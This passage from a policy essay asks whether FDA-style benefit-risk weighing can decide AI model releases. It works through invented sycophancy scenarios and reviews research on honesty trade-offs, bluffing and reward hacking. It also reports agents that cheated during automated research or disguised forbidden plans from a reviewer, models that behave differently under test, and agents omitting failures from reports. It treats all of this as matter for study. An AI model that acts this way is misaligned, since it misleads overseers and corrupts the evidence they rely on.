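Besides releasing the update to everyone or abandoning it, the company could use the update for work tasks and the current version for advice, or delay the release and retrain the model.

Restricting the update to work tasks would keep all of the benefit and cause none of the additional harm if the company could separate the two uses perfectly. Suppose instead that its software lets 10% of advice conversations through to the new version and sends 5% of work tasks to the old one. The company then gets 17,100 additional completed tasks and three additional serious cases. The net benefits per million conversations, compared with keeping the current version, are:

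| Option | Ana (weight 400) | Ben (weight 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 6,000 | −12,000 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Release for work tasks only | 15,900 | 14,100 |
| Delay and retrain: before the fix | 0 | 0 |
| Delay and retrain: after a complete fix | 18,000 | 18,000 |

Ana and Ben disagree about a general release, but both prefer a restricted release to either a general release or a refusal. A restricted release resembles the FDA's approval of some drugs for narrower indications. However, the company must keep two versions running, and some conversations do not fit either category. A user who asks for help with a business plan has a work task, but may also be about to put their savings into the business. If the updated model praises bad business plans more often, some of the harm will occur in the 300,000 conversations that the company considered safe.

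Retraining is worthwhile if it works. Anthropic used the patterns it had found in sycophantic conversations to train its next models, and Claude Opus 4.7 had half its predecessor's rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance. The company cannot say how much of the drop was due to the new training, because many other things had also changed. A fix can also be incomplete, as GPT-6.2 Astra's reports on its own work showed.

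Delay may look like a compromise that would satisfy both reviewers, but it does not settle the disagreement over whether to release the update in the meantime. Suppose the fix takes four weeks and users have a million conversations a week. Each week of delay forgoes 18,000 completed tasks and avoids 30 serious cases, so the break-even weight is 600 for one week, for four, or for any other number. Compared with a delay, releasing the update now and replacing it after four weeks has a net benefit of

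4 × (18,000 − weight × 30)

This comes to 24,000 tasks for Ana, so she would release the update now and replace it when the fix is ready. It comes to −48,000 for Ben, so he would wait. The length of the delay changes the size of each figure but not its sign.

Ana should also wait in two situations. In the first, the harm outlasts the fix in a way her weight does not include. Her weight should already cover all the harm from a job lost during the four weeks, including the months of unemployment that follow, but it might not cover a lasting change in habits. If users learn to take their problems to a flattering model instead of a frank friend, they may go on making worse decisions after the company has replaced it. If each serious case during the four weeks leads to another one later, the harm doubles, the break-even weight falls to 300, and Ana should wait. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim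 and colleagues makes such a change conceivable, but nobody followed the participants after they stopped using the model.

In the other situation, releasing the update weakens the company's incentive to fix it. Once customers are paying for the new version, managers may move the engineers to the next one. Over ten weeks, a four-week delay followed by a fixed model is worth 6 × 18,000 = 108,000 tasks. If Ana releases the flawed version now and the fix still arrives after four weeks, the total is 4 × 6,000 + 6 × 18,000 = 132,000. If the fix slips to week six, the total is also 108,000, and if it slips further, waiting is better. Without the pressure of a blocked launch, the fix could easily slip by more than two weeks.

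The strength of that incentive depends partly on whether users like the fault. If flattery brings people back, as Cheng and colleagues found, removing it will cause some loss of use. If users slightly prefer a less sycophantic model, as in the experiment on economic decisions, the company has a commercial reason to fix the fault quickly. A company could reduce the problem by announcing, at release, a date on which it will withdraw the flawed version if the fix is not ready.

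### Who gains and who is harmed

After the calculation, Ana and Ben disagree only about how bad a serious case is and how often one occurs. More scores in mathematics and programming would not help settle either question.

But a single total doesn't show the size of the harm. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week with the hypothetical update, there would be 9 million additional completed tasks and 15,000 additional serious cases each week. The break-even weight would still be 600. Someone who approves the update because 30 serious cases per million conversations sounds low should also be willing to approve it at 15,000 a week.

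The total also doesn't account for whether the same people gain and lose. A patient who takes natalizumab gets both the chance of benefit and the risk, and can decide whether to accept them. In the invented update, an accountant gets a spreadsheet finished while a stranger in an unhappy marriage gets bad advice. If the stranger never uses the model for work, the update only adds to their risk. Adding up the two results assumes that half-hours saved by thousands of people can make up for one person's lost job, which many people would reject whatever the total.

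Some of the people harmed will not be users and will not have consented to the risk. When a sycophantic model persuades someone that they were right in a quarrel, the other person may never get an apology. If a parent quits a job on bad advice, the children lose the income too. The company can include these harms when it sets the weight of a serious case, but it could forget to. It would be safer to report the estimated effects separately for people who use the model for work, people who ask it for advice, and people who never use it.

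## Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

An AI model can harm people who never use it, which few medicines do. This is one of six differences that could undermine the comparison with medicine. From least to most serious, they are the number of people one model reaches, the lack of a prescriber, the possibility of correcting a fault through training, the lack of a fixed use, harms whose probability is unknown, and the effect of dishonesty on the evidence about a model.

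Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and a regulator can then forbid its release, would suit the most advanced AI models. They find that it fits poorly in several ways: the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain, the risks can spread, and many organizations share in building, modifying and running the models. They are mainly concerned with catastrophes, so not all of their points apply to a model that flatters its users.

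### One model reaches hundreds of millions of people

People who ask the same model for advice may all get the same mistake, unlike people who ask different friends. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a different accountant, and each accountant has a 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule. About ten companies will file wrong returns. If all 1,000 instead use one model with a 1% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 99% chance that none will file a wrong return and a 1% chance that all of them will. The expected number of wrong returns is ten in both cases, so the formula for net benefit gives the same result, even though a tax office can correct ten returns much more easily than 1,000.

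Carpenter and Ezell describe the risks of AI models as contagious. A failed drug usually goes unused, so it is unlikely to hurt anyone. But a thief could copy a rejected model and run it anywhere, so blocking its release does not remove all of the risk. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval before they even train a large model. Developers might also move to countries with looser rules, and their models could still affect people elsewhere. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell consider common international rules far more important for AI than for medicines.

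The people who bear the harm may also have little power over the people who use the model. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo on an expert discussion, distinguishes the users of an AI system from its subjects. If a landlord uses a model to screen tenants, the landlord is the user and the applicants are the subjects, who may be rejected because of the model's errors.

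The FDA already counts infections that patients pass on and opioids that reach people other than the patient, so an AI company can include people other than its users in its assessment. It can account for shared errors by giving a harm more weight when many cases occur at once. Both changes only add to the regulators' method. Theft is harder to include, but it matters mostly for models with dangerous abilities. A stolen copy of GPT-6.1 Astra would be worrying much more because of what it can do than because it misreports its work.

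### Nobody prescribes a chat model

A doctor checks that a patient has the condition a drug treats, looks for reasons not to prescribe it, and often sees the patient again. Insurers can refuse to pay for a drug they consider useless. The AI Now Institute memo calls these checks an important second line of defence when the regulator's review has not been rigorous enough. Carpenter and Ezell add the courts, where injured patients can sue, and note that similar institutions for AI are at an early stage. The FDA can approve a drug whose benefits only narrowly outweigh its risks partly because it expects doctors to keep the drug from the wrong patients. An AI company that releases a model with an equally narrow balance has no equivalent of the doctor to keep it from the wrong users.

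But many drugs, such as aspirin, are also sold without a prescription. U.S. law requires one for drugs that people cannot use safely without a practitioner's supervision. To switch a prescription drug to over-the-counter sale, a company generally has to show that ordinary buyers understand the label, can tell whether the drug suits them, and use it correctly. The FDA still weighs benefits against risks, but it does so for people who choose the drug themselves.

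Dishonesty and sycophancy do badly by this standard, because users often cannot tell that an agent has left a failed step out of its report or that a plan the model praised is bad. An AI company could measure the problem the way drug companies test labels, by giving ordinary users a set of finished jobs, some with concealed failures, and counting how many of the bad ones they accept.

No one prescribes an AI model, so its release cannot carry most of the conditions that depend on selecting patients, but its benefits can still be weighed against its risks. Large business customers are a partial exception. A bank's technical staff can test an update and refuse to install it, much as a hospital decides which drugs to stock.

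### Can further training remove the fault?

Natalizumab's benefit and its risk of a brain infection probably come from the same action on immune cells, and nobody knows how to separate them. An AI company may be able to retrain its model to remove a fault, such as dishonesty, and keep the model's new abilities. If so, releasing the model with the fault is a choice. How often this is true depends on whether honesty and capability trade off in training.

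Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a trade-off and then removed most of it. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers, so the models got no reward for admitting that they did not know. Afterwards the models hardly ever said "I don't know", even when a problem lacked the information needed to solve it. They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable, and rewarded "I don't know" on those.

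| Model | Admits not knowing, ordinary training | Admits not knowing, with unanswerable problems | School maths correct, ordinary training | School maths correct, with unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 80% | 80% |

The change worked for three of the four models but reduced accuracy slightly. If one question in ten were unanswerable, the changed training would prevent 88 invented answers per 1,000 questions and lose 45 correct ones, based on the figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The same model lost no accuracy on a harder set of 500 problems. Some trade-off remained, but it was much smaller than a comparison of the models before and after ordinary training would suggest.

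Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward of this kind teaches a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model examines a computer program. It can call the program buggy and give an input that makes it fail, which a test can confirm. Or it can call the program correct, which no test can prove. Suppose the reward is r for a confirmed bug and b for the word "correct", which nobody checks. If the model finds a working input in a share p of its attempts, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns p × r on average, while a bluff always earns b. Honesty should therefore survive when

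p × r / b > 1

One of the programming models started with p = 0.735. If a confirmed bug earns a reward of 1 and "correct" earns 0.6, the ratio is 0.735/0.6, or about 1.2, and honesty earns more reward than bluffing. If "correct" earns 0.8, the ratio drops to 0.92 and bluffing earns more.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on small open models in seven settings. Many training runs with a ratio below 1 ended with a model that was honest in 20% or fewer of the relevant cases, but no run with a ratio above 1 did. Greater ability made honesty easier to sustain. On a logic task, the researchers trained a model to give more valid proofs, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. All three runs of the improved model stayed at least 60% honest at a payoff where none of the original model's three runs did. But when the reward for bugs was too large, at a ratio of 3, two programming models called about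 half of all correct programs buggy.

A model that is unsure has to guess or abstain, so its developers cannot avoid every trade-off. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes models trained on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. The model trained without a penalty was right about 84% of the time and wrong about 16%. If each wrong answer cancels out 20 right ones, its score is 0.84 − 20 × 0.16, or about −2.4. A model trained with a penalty of 10 scored about 0.56 by the same measure, but it did worse than the first model when wrong answers carried no penalty. No single model was best at every penalty. A company therefore chooses how heavily to weigh errors when it trains a model, even if it never writes that weight down.

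A common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer flattering answers, so training on their preferences teaches models to flatter. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) develops this into a theoretical argument that better data or more training will not cure sycophancy as long as raters prefer an attempt to help over an admission of uncertainty. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and before any training on preferences, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. This suggests that sycophancy comes largely from the examples developers choose, which they can change.

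Two of these models later underwent reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which improves mathematical ability. Sycophancy rose in five of six comparisons, by about 12 percentage points in one and less than five in the other four. Training for ability may therefore add some sycophancy, but it was not the main source in these models. The models were small, and the results do not show that training on preferences is harmless in a product like GPT-4o, whose developers rewarded it directly for users' approval.

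Some losses of honesty bring no gain in ability. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that adding 1% of bad examples to one model's training data reduced its honesty score by 25%, without a systematic change in its capabilities. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The models' rate of wrong answers to factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 when users stated a false belief. Four of the five did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Three of the models were also trained to sound cold, and those versions made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. A company that trained a model to sound warmer in this way would be trading accuracy for warmth, which users may value but which doesn't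 make the model more capable.

In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which compares models for use by the Dutch government, GPT-5 had the highest score for factual accuracy and the lowest for honesty. Across all the models, however, those with higher factual scores tended to score slightly higher for honesty. GPT-5's results alone cannot show that accuracy and honesty conflict, because its developers may have trained it differently.

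A company may be able to reduce a known fault in an AI model with little training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent and test training methods against ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The best method for each fault took about 30 minutes of training on one chip and reduced the fault on a test the agents had not seen. But the fixes were often incomplete. In the comparisons reported for sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

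The experiment is also weaker evidence about capability than it first appears. The researchers rejected a method only if the new model's whole confidence interval on a capability test lay below the original model's score. A modest loss could pass this check, whereas a non-inferiority test would require the researchers to rule it out. They also tested only mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. OpenAI's difficulty with GPT-6.1 Astra concerned persistence in long tasks, which none of these tests measures.

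Reducing one fault in a model can make another worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that methods which reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task) increased sycophancy. The increase was largest in models that had not yet been trained as assistants and nearly absent in those that had.

Several findings suggest that a dishonest model often has the truth available. After Bottman and Oblomkov's models had learned to bluff on a logic task, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from their internal activity. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) made six of seven models more honest by adjusting this kind of activity without retraining. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models moral dilemmas in which honesty had a downside.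 The models were more honest when they reasoned before answering, whereas people tend to become less honest with time to think.

On this evidence, a company should try to fix a loss of honesty before calling it a necessary result of greater ability. It should compare the update with both the version in use and the same update after further training. But the regulators' method still applies until a fix is ready, and to any fault that remains afterwards, such as the omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra's reports.

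### No fixed use and no fixed product

The FDA can weigh a drug's benefits against its risks because it knows what the drug is for. A chat model has many uses, and the balance of benefit and risk depends on how often people choose each one. The worked assessment assumed 300,000 work tasks and 100,000 requests for personal advice per million conversations, which gave the invented update a break-even weight of 600 completed tasks per serious case. If there are 200,000 of each instead, the update adds 12,000 completed tasks and 60 serious cases, and the break-even weight falls to 200. Ana, who puts the weight at 400, would now refuse the update she had approved, even though the model is the same.

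Releasing a model can change what people use it for. A warmer model may attract more people who want to talk about their marriages, where its flattery does the most harm.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that an AI model is also hard to define as a product. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, but AI companies and their customers keep changing a model after its release by training it further or adding software that gives it tools and instructions. Any of these changes can alter the risks, and the organizations making the changes may know too little about the underlying model to test them well.

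*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an early draft, describes two ways a regulator could get the definition of a new product wrong. If too many modified models count as new, inspectors will be spread so thinly that they miss real dangers, and if too few count, dangerous models will escape inspection. The problem would grow if AI models began to produce new models themselves.

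Constant modification also makes evidence hard to combine. The FDA can pool the results of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. Suppose 1,000 companies run differently modified versions of an agent, and three of them report lost records. An investigator can't tell from the count alone whether the agent has a fault that affects some companies or the three caused the losses with their own changes.

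The natural reply is to assess a model separately for each type of use. The AI Now Institute memo takes this view because the safety and effectiveness of an AI product are easiest to test in a particular application. For the underlying models, whose possible harms are too varied to list, it suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle systemic risk. It also recommends mandatory documentation of these models, so that application developers have information to work from.

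Under this approach, an AI company would fill in one table for programming, another for medical questions and another for advice about relationships. It would have to name a benefit in each, which would be useful because the memo finds a lack of clear evidence about the specific benefits of AI. Similarly, when groups of patients respond differently to a drug, the FDA requires the label to describe the differences. The company could also define the product as the model together with its instructions and tools, and retest it when any of these change.

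The company can assess each use separately, but if its software cannot tell the uses apart, it has to make one release decision for all of them. It could add up the tables, but the result would depend on a forecast of how people will use the model. Or it could require that no important use get worse, which would block the invented update because of its effect on personal advice. This strict rule would sometimes deny users a large improvement because of a small loss elsewhere. It still seems the better starting point, because it prevents a loss for people in distress from being masked by a gain for programmers. The company could depart from the rule if it explained why.

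Benefit-risk weighing therefore cannot produce a single verdict on an AI model, which matters more than losing the conditions that depend on a prescriber. It can only produce narrower judgments about particular uses, and some uses will be left out because nobody has thought of them yet.

### Harms with no known probability

Liver damage from drugs is serious, but doctors know how to look for it, can measure it in the blood, and have records of what happens to patients afterwards. A reviewer can therefore estimate both how often it will occur and how bad it will be. Carpenter illustrates what such an estimate needs with a simple model from insurance. If N harmful events happen in a given period and each has its own cost Y, then

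total harm = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N

The total expected harm is the expected number of harmful events multiplied by the average harm per event. To use this formula, we must be able to recognize an event, distinguish it from other events and estimate its harm. Medicine took a century or more to be able to do this for most drugs.

For some possible harms of advanced AI, such as a model that takes over a power grid or develops a biological weapon, there is no reliable estimate of either the probability or the severity. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the death toll at a billion, while another puts the chance at 1 in 10 million and the death toll at a million. The first estimate implies a million expected deaths a year, and the second implies 0.1. A reviewer could justify almost any decision by choosing a figure in that range.

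Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two degrees of ignorance. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. In the second, deeper kind, they cannot list all the events. Tests help less with the second kind, because testers look for what they have already imagined. For example, the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, an error the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem. More capable models make that assumption riskier because they may create new ways for things to go wrong.

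Carpenter and Ezell consider this mismatch perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI, alongside the difficulty of enforcing its rules. The FDA's method depends on large samples and well-defined risks. For a favourable assessment, the FDA guidance also requires the sponsor to have sufficiently characterized the drug's benefits and risks. A regulator that applied this requirement strictly to catastrophic risks would probably have to refuse every advanced model.

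As a remedy, Carpenter suggests "speculative pathology", in which people, and perhaps AI models, write detailed accounts of disasters that have not happened, much as armies play war games. The idea has some precedent, since researchers described poisonings before they could count them. He adds that a frightening story should not by itself justify the strictest possible rule, and that anyone who imagines a disaster should also consider how people would respond to it.

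*An FDA for AI?* also replies that regulators can learn. The FDA began in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them from sale, and gained the power to approve them before sale only decades later. European countries long had looser rules than the United States and then made them stricter, which suggests that competition between countries need not weaken regulation. But regulators can learn from a mistake only if it is survivable, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst outcomes might be irreversible.

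For harms of this kind, a company cannot weigh benefits against risks at all. It can instead set fixed limits, such as a rule that a model with certain dangerous abilities stays unreleased until specified safeguards are in place. Choosing the limits still takes judgment, but no one has to claim to know a probability. The objection hardly applies to most false reports and flattering answers, however, because a company can define them, count them in a sample and assess the harm they do. Not knowing the risk from biological weapons doesn't justify ignoring harms that can be counted, such as lost customer records.

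### Dishonesty distorts the evidence

A dishonest AI model can alter the evidence its developers use to judge it, whereas a drug that damages the liver does not alter the blood test that reveals the damage. This undermines benefit-risk weighing more than unknown probabilities do, because it can affect every figure in the assessment, including the benefits.

Suppose the current version of an agent completes 74 of 100 jobs and falsely reports success on one more. The update completes 76 and falsely reports success on four. If the company counts the jobs each version reports as finished, the score rises from 75 to 80. Only two of those five extra jobs were completed, and the other three are false reports that the company has counted as benefits.

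Users cannot reliably correct the error. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, people preferred flattering models even when the models gave them bad advice, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

The problem grows when AI models help to develop and test other models. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents produced 1,601 training methods, and a monitoring system followed by a closer review found cheating in 39 cases. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and a few had disguised a forbidden plan so the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more deceptive agent could have put false results into the evidence for a release.

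Models also distort test results when they recognize a test and behave differently in it. For these reasons, honesty seems to belong with the FDA's requirements for truthful labels and sound data, which a sponsor must meet no matter how large the benefits are.

That conclusion does not hold for every lapse. A company can count small lapses as ordinary side effects if it has evidence that does not depend on the model's own reports. In the example, the update reported success on 80 jobs. If an auditor inspects the results and finds that 5% of these reports are false, the true figure is 76, and the company can weigh the gain of two jobs against the harm of three more false reports.

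The correction depends on the accuracy of the audit. If the auditor catches only half of the false reports, then 10% of the jobs reported as complete were not, rather than 5%, and the update completed 72 jobs rather than 76. That is two fewer than the current version completed, so a small error in measuring honesty has made a loss look like a gain.

A company should therefore weigh a lapse against a model's benefits only if it can check the lapse independently. It can measure how often a model wrongly praises business plans by asking human experts to judge a sample of answers, and how often it gives false reports about database transfers by inspecting the databases. But if a model hides its actions from the people who monitor it, or behaves well only when it detects a test, the company does not know how large the fault is or how far to trust the other results. It then has no reliable estimate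 of the benefits or the risks, and the FDA's rule on insufficient information would mean refusing the release.

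## Who should do the weighing

It matters who applies the regulators' method, because it works only if they are prepared to reject a product when the evidence is insufficient. An AI company in that position has to reject its own product and bear the cost.

### What makes the FDA a credible judge

FDA reviewers generally can't own shares in drug companies, and their salaries are the same whether they approve or refuse an application. An AI company's managers are judging a product they have already spent heavily on, and many hold shares that a successful launch could make more valuable. They may be sincere and still interpret an ambiguous result as favorable.

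A drug's sponsor also fixes the main outcome and the statistical test before its decisive trials, often after discussing them with the FDA, so neither side can easily change them later. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra had not met the company's safety standard, but the public doesn't know what the standard was or when the company set it.

The FDA publishes its reasons for approving a drug. Until 2025 it usually kept its refusal letters confidential, and the companies' accounts of them were selective. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) compared 61 such letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases matched only 14% of the FDA's statements. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients on the drug, but only one press release mentioned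 it.

The FDA hears from outside experts on difficult applications, usually in public. Under the U.S. Code, a sponsor facing refusal can ask for a hearing and then challenge the decision in a federal appeals court. These rights protect sponsors from arbitrary decisions and give the FDA a reason to write down an argument that would hold up in court.

The FDA is not fully independent of the companies it regulates. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that company fees help pay for the reviews, that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay those fees, and that people move between the agency and the industry. A reviewer who hopes for a job at a drug company also has a conflict of interest, though a weaker one than a manager judging their own product.

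### The case for approval by a regulator

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Hinton said on a podcast that a drug company must do work costing around a billion dollars to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, and that AI companies should face at least a similar requirement. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) also reports his guess that things could become much worse within a year or two. He does not want to halt AI, which he considers too useful to stop, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). His proposal would make the developer prove that a model is safe before the public uses it.

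Jackson, who approved of OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that the public cannot count on the next company to decide the same way. Rivals may use the delay to win customers, and companies that are behind have the most to gain by ignoring a safety problem. He also doubts that OpenAI reports its own failures reliably, because it seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

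The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, but its report makes a good argument for requiring approval before release. Before the FDA could demand evidence, companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked. The approval requirement gave them one, since they could not sell a drug without meeting it. Fines are a weaker incentive because a rich company can treat them as a cost of doing business. The institute therefore thinks a regulator has the most influence before release.

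This argument applies to sycophancy. In the worked assessment, the most important unknown was how often bad advice led to serious harm, and measuring it would have required following hundreds of thousands of users. A company has little commercial reason to pay for such a study, especially if the result might stop a launch. It would have a strong reason if a regulator refused to approve the model without the study.

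*Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, recommends that regulators examine the safety evidence themselves at several points in a model's development, instead of relying on the developer's assessment. Mandatory fees from the industry would fund this work. AI Now criticizes the FDA's fees mostly because they give companies influence over the agency's budget, so a fee that Congress fixed by law would address much of that criticism.

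### The case against

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that an agency with power over releases could be captured by the industry or misused for political ends, and that companies would not know what standard they had to meet. Its main example is the White House's treatment of Anthropic. An executive order had set up officially voluntary evaluations of advanced models. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the ban so hard to carry out that it shut the models down for weeks. The government did not publicly explain what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

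This is good evidence of what officials can do with an unclear power over releases, but weaker evidence against a system like the FDA's, as Cato concedes. Cato considers FDA-style approval a bad way to govern AI, but says a process set up by Congress would at least provide published reasons, opportunities to appeal and limits on what officials may do. It wants Congress to write such limits into a law that covers only significant risks.

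The danger of political misuse depends on what the regulator tests. An inspector can check whether an agent reported a database transfer truthfully by counting the records. A test for sycophancy requires someone to decide which of a user's opinions a model was wrong to endorse, and an official could use that power against a company whose model disagrees with the government. Any federal sycophancy standard would be safer if it excluded political questions.

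Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that delay can also do harm. People blame officials when an approved drug kills someone, but rarely when patients die waiting for a good drug to be approved, so officials tend to be too cautious. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. Start-ups and university laboratories often cannot afford the lawyers and delayed launches that large companies can. The article also argues that requiring approval for software that produces speech could violate the First Amendment.

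The comparison of 15 years with 15 months exaggerates the problem, because most of the 15 years go into research and trials and only a small part into the FDA's review. Carpenter and Ezell likewise say that the main cost of approval lies in the experiments that precede the decision. A company can run many of the equivalent tests on an AI model in days. But studies of what happens to users still take months, and a regulator that demanded such a study for every update would leave people with old models much of the time.

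### What the two kinds of error have cost in medicine

A regulator can approve a harmful drug or delay a good one. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of nearly 12 years. Three were later withdrawn, and the FDA issued a boxed warning or safety announcement for another 68, so 32% had a safety problem after approval. Most of those 68 were probably still worth approving, so the study mainly shows how much the FDA doesn't know when it approves a drug. Drugs approved close to a review deadline had nearly twice the rate of later safety problems, which supports Carpenter and colleagues' earlier finding on deadlines.

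The harm from delay is harder to measure, because nobody records the patients a missing drug would have saved. Out of Control gives the example of beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients years after they reached Europeans. It cites unnamed experts who estimate that the delay caused thousands of deaths a year. Such estimates rely partly on hindsight, since the large trials showing that these drugs prevent deaths after a heart attack were not published until the early 1980s.

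Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated both errors in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. From 1992, drug companies paid fees to the agency, which used them to hire more reviewers and shorten reviews. The researchers estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs sooner. As an extreme upper limit, they put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000 years. Even the lower estimate of the gain is two and a half times this loss. The loss excludes harm from drugs that stayed on the market, so the true comparison may be less favourable to faster review.

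Faster reviews therefore seem to have saved more life than was lost because of them. But the drugs still had to pass their trials, so this is an argument for giving a regulator enough staff and provides little evidence about whether to have one.

For an AI update, the cost of a review depends on how long a bad version would otherwise stay in use. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and a week with a bad update does four times as much harm as a week with a good one does good. A four-week review that catches every bad update delays the nine good ones, at an average cost of

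0.9 × 4 weeks × 1 = 3.6

where 1 is the benefit of a good update for one week. For each week that a bad update would have remained in use, the review saves

0.1 × 4 = 0.4

The review is worthwhile if bad updates would otherwise last more than 3.6 / 0.4 = 9 weeks. If the review takes one week instead of four, the threshold falls to just over two weeks.

OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days. On these figures, if all faults were noticed that quickly, the burden of reviewing every update would have outweighed the benefit. But if an agent leaves failed steps out of its reports, the fault could easily go undetected for nine weeks, because customers don't know there is anything to complain about. The case for outside review is therefore stronger for concealed faults than for obvious ones, unless an obvious fault can cause irreversible harm in its first few days.

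### What a workable system needs

Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that make drug approval possible. The regulator can identify the product and the company, measure the risk with established tests, check that those tests took place, and detect companies that develop products in secret. A manageable number of drug companies also helps.

The fit with AI is poor in general, but updates to the leading chat models meet some of these conditions. Few companies make these models, the companies are well known, and the releases are public. The main gap is in testing, because an AI company can test and discard candidates without anyone outside knowing. A sponsor can hardly keep a drug trial secret, since it involves hospitals, patients and outside statisticians.

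Congress could close that gap without giving anyone a veto by requiring companies to register each decisive safety test before running it and to report every result. AI Now argues that even FDA-style record-keeping would be a large improvement on current practice. The records would also help investigators establish later what the company knew. The drawback of leaving out a veto is that a veto and a testing requirement reinforce each other. Carpenter and Ezell explain that companies test more, and follow the regulator's methods more closely, when they need its permission to sell. Companies also behave better when they expect to need permission again, and this incentive could work well on a company that releases several updates a year.

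Outside audits need people and methods that are in short supply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework proposed by OpenAI because its audits and evaluations depend on methods that don't yet exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says there is no independent market for checking AI companies and recommends that the government do the checking until one develops. Tests for false reports by AI agents could be among the first ready, since an auditor can compare what an agent reported with what it did.

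### American rules in December 2026

No federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. The main federal constraint is a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

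Voluntary audits cover only what the companies allow, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate in September. They asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

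| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests the model | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Approval before release | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

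Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a sponsor from each party. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises both civil penalties and due process. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and GPT-4o had five major updates in less time than that.

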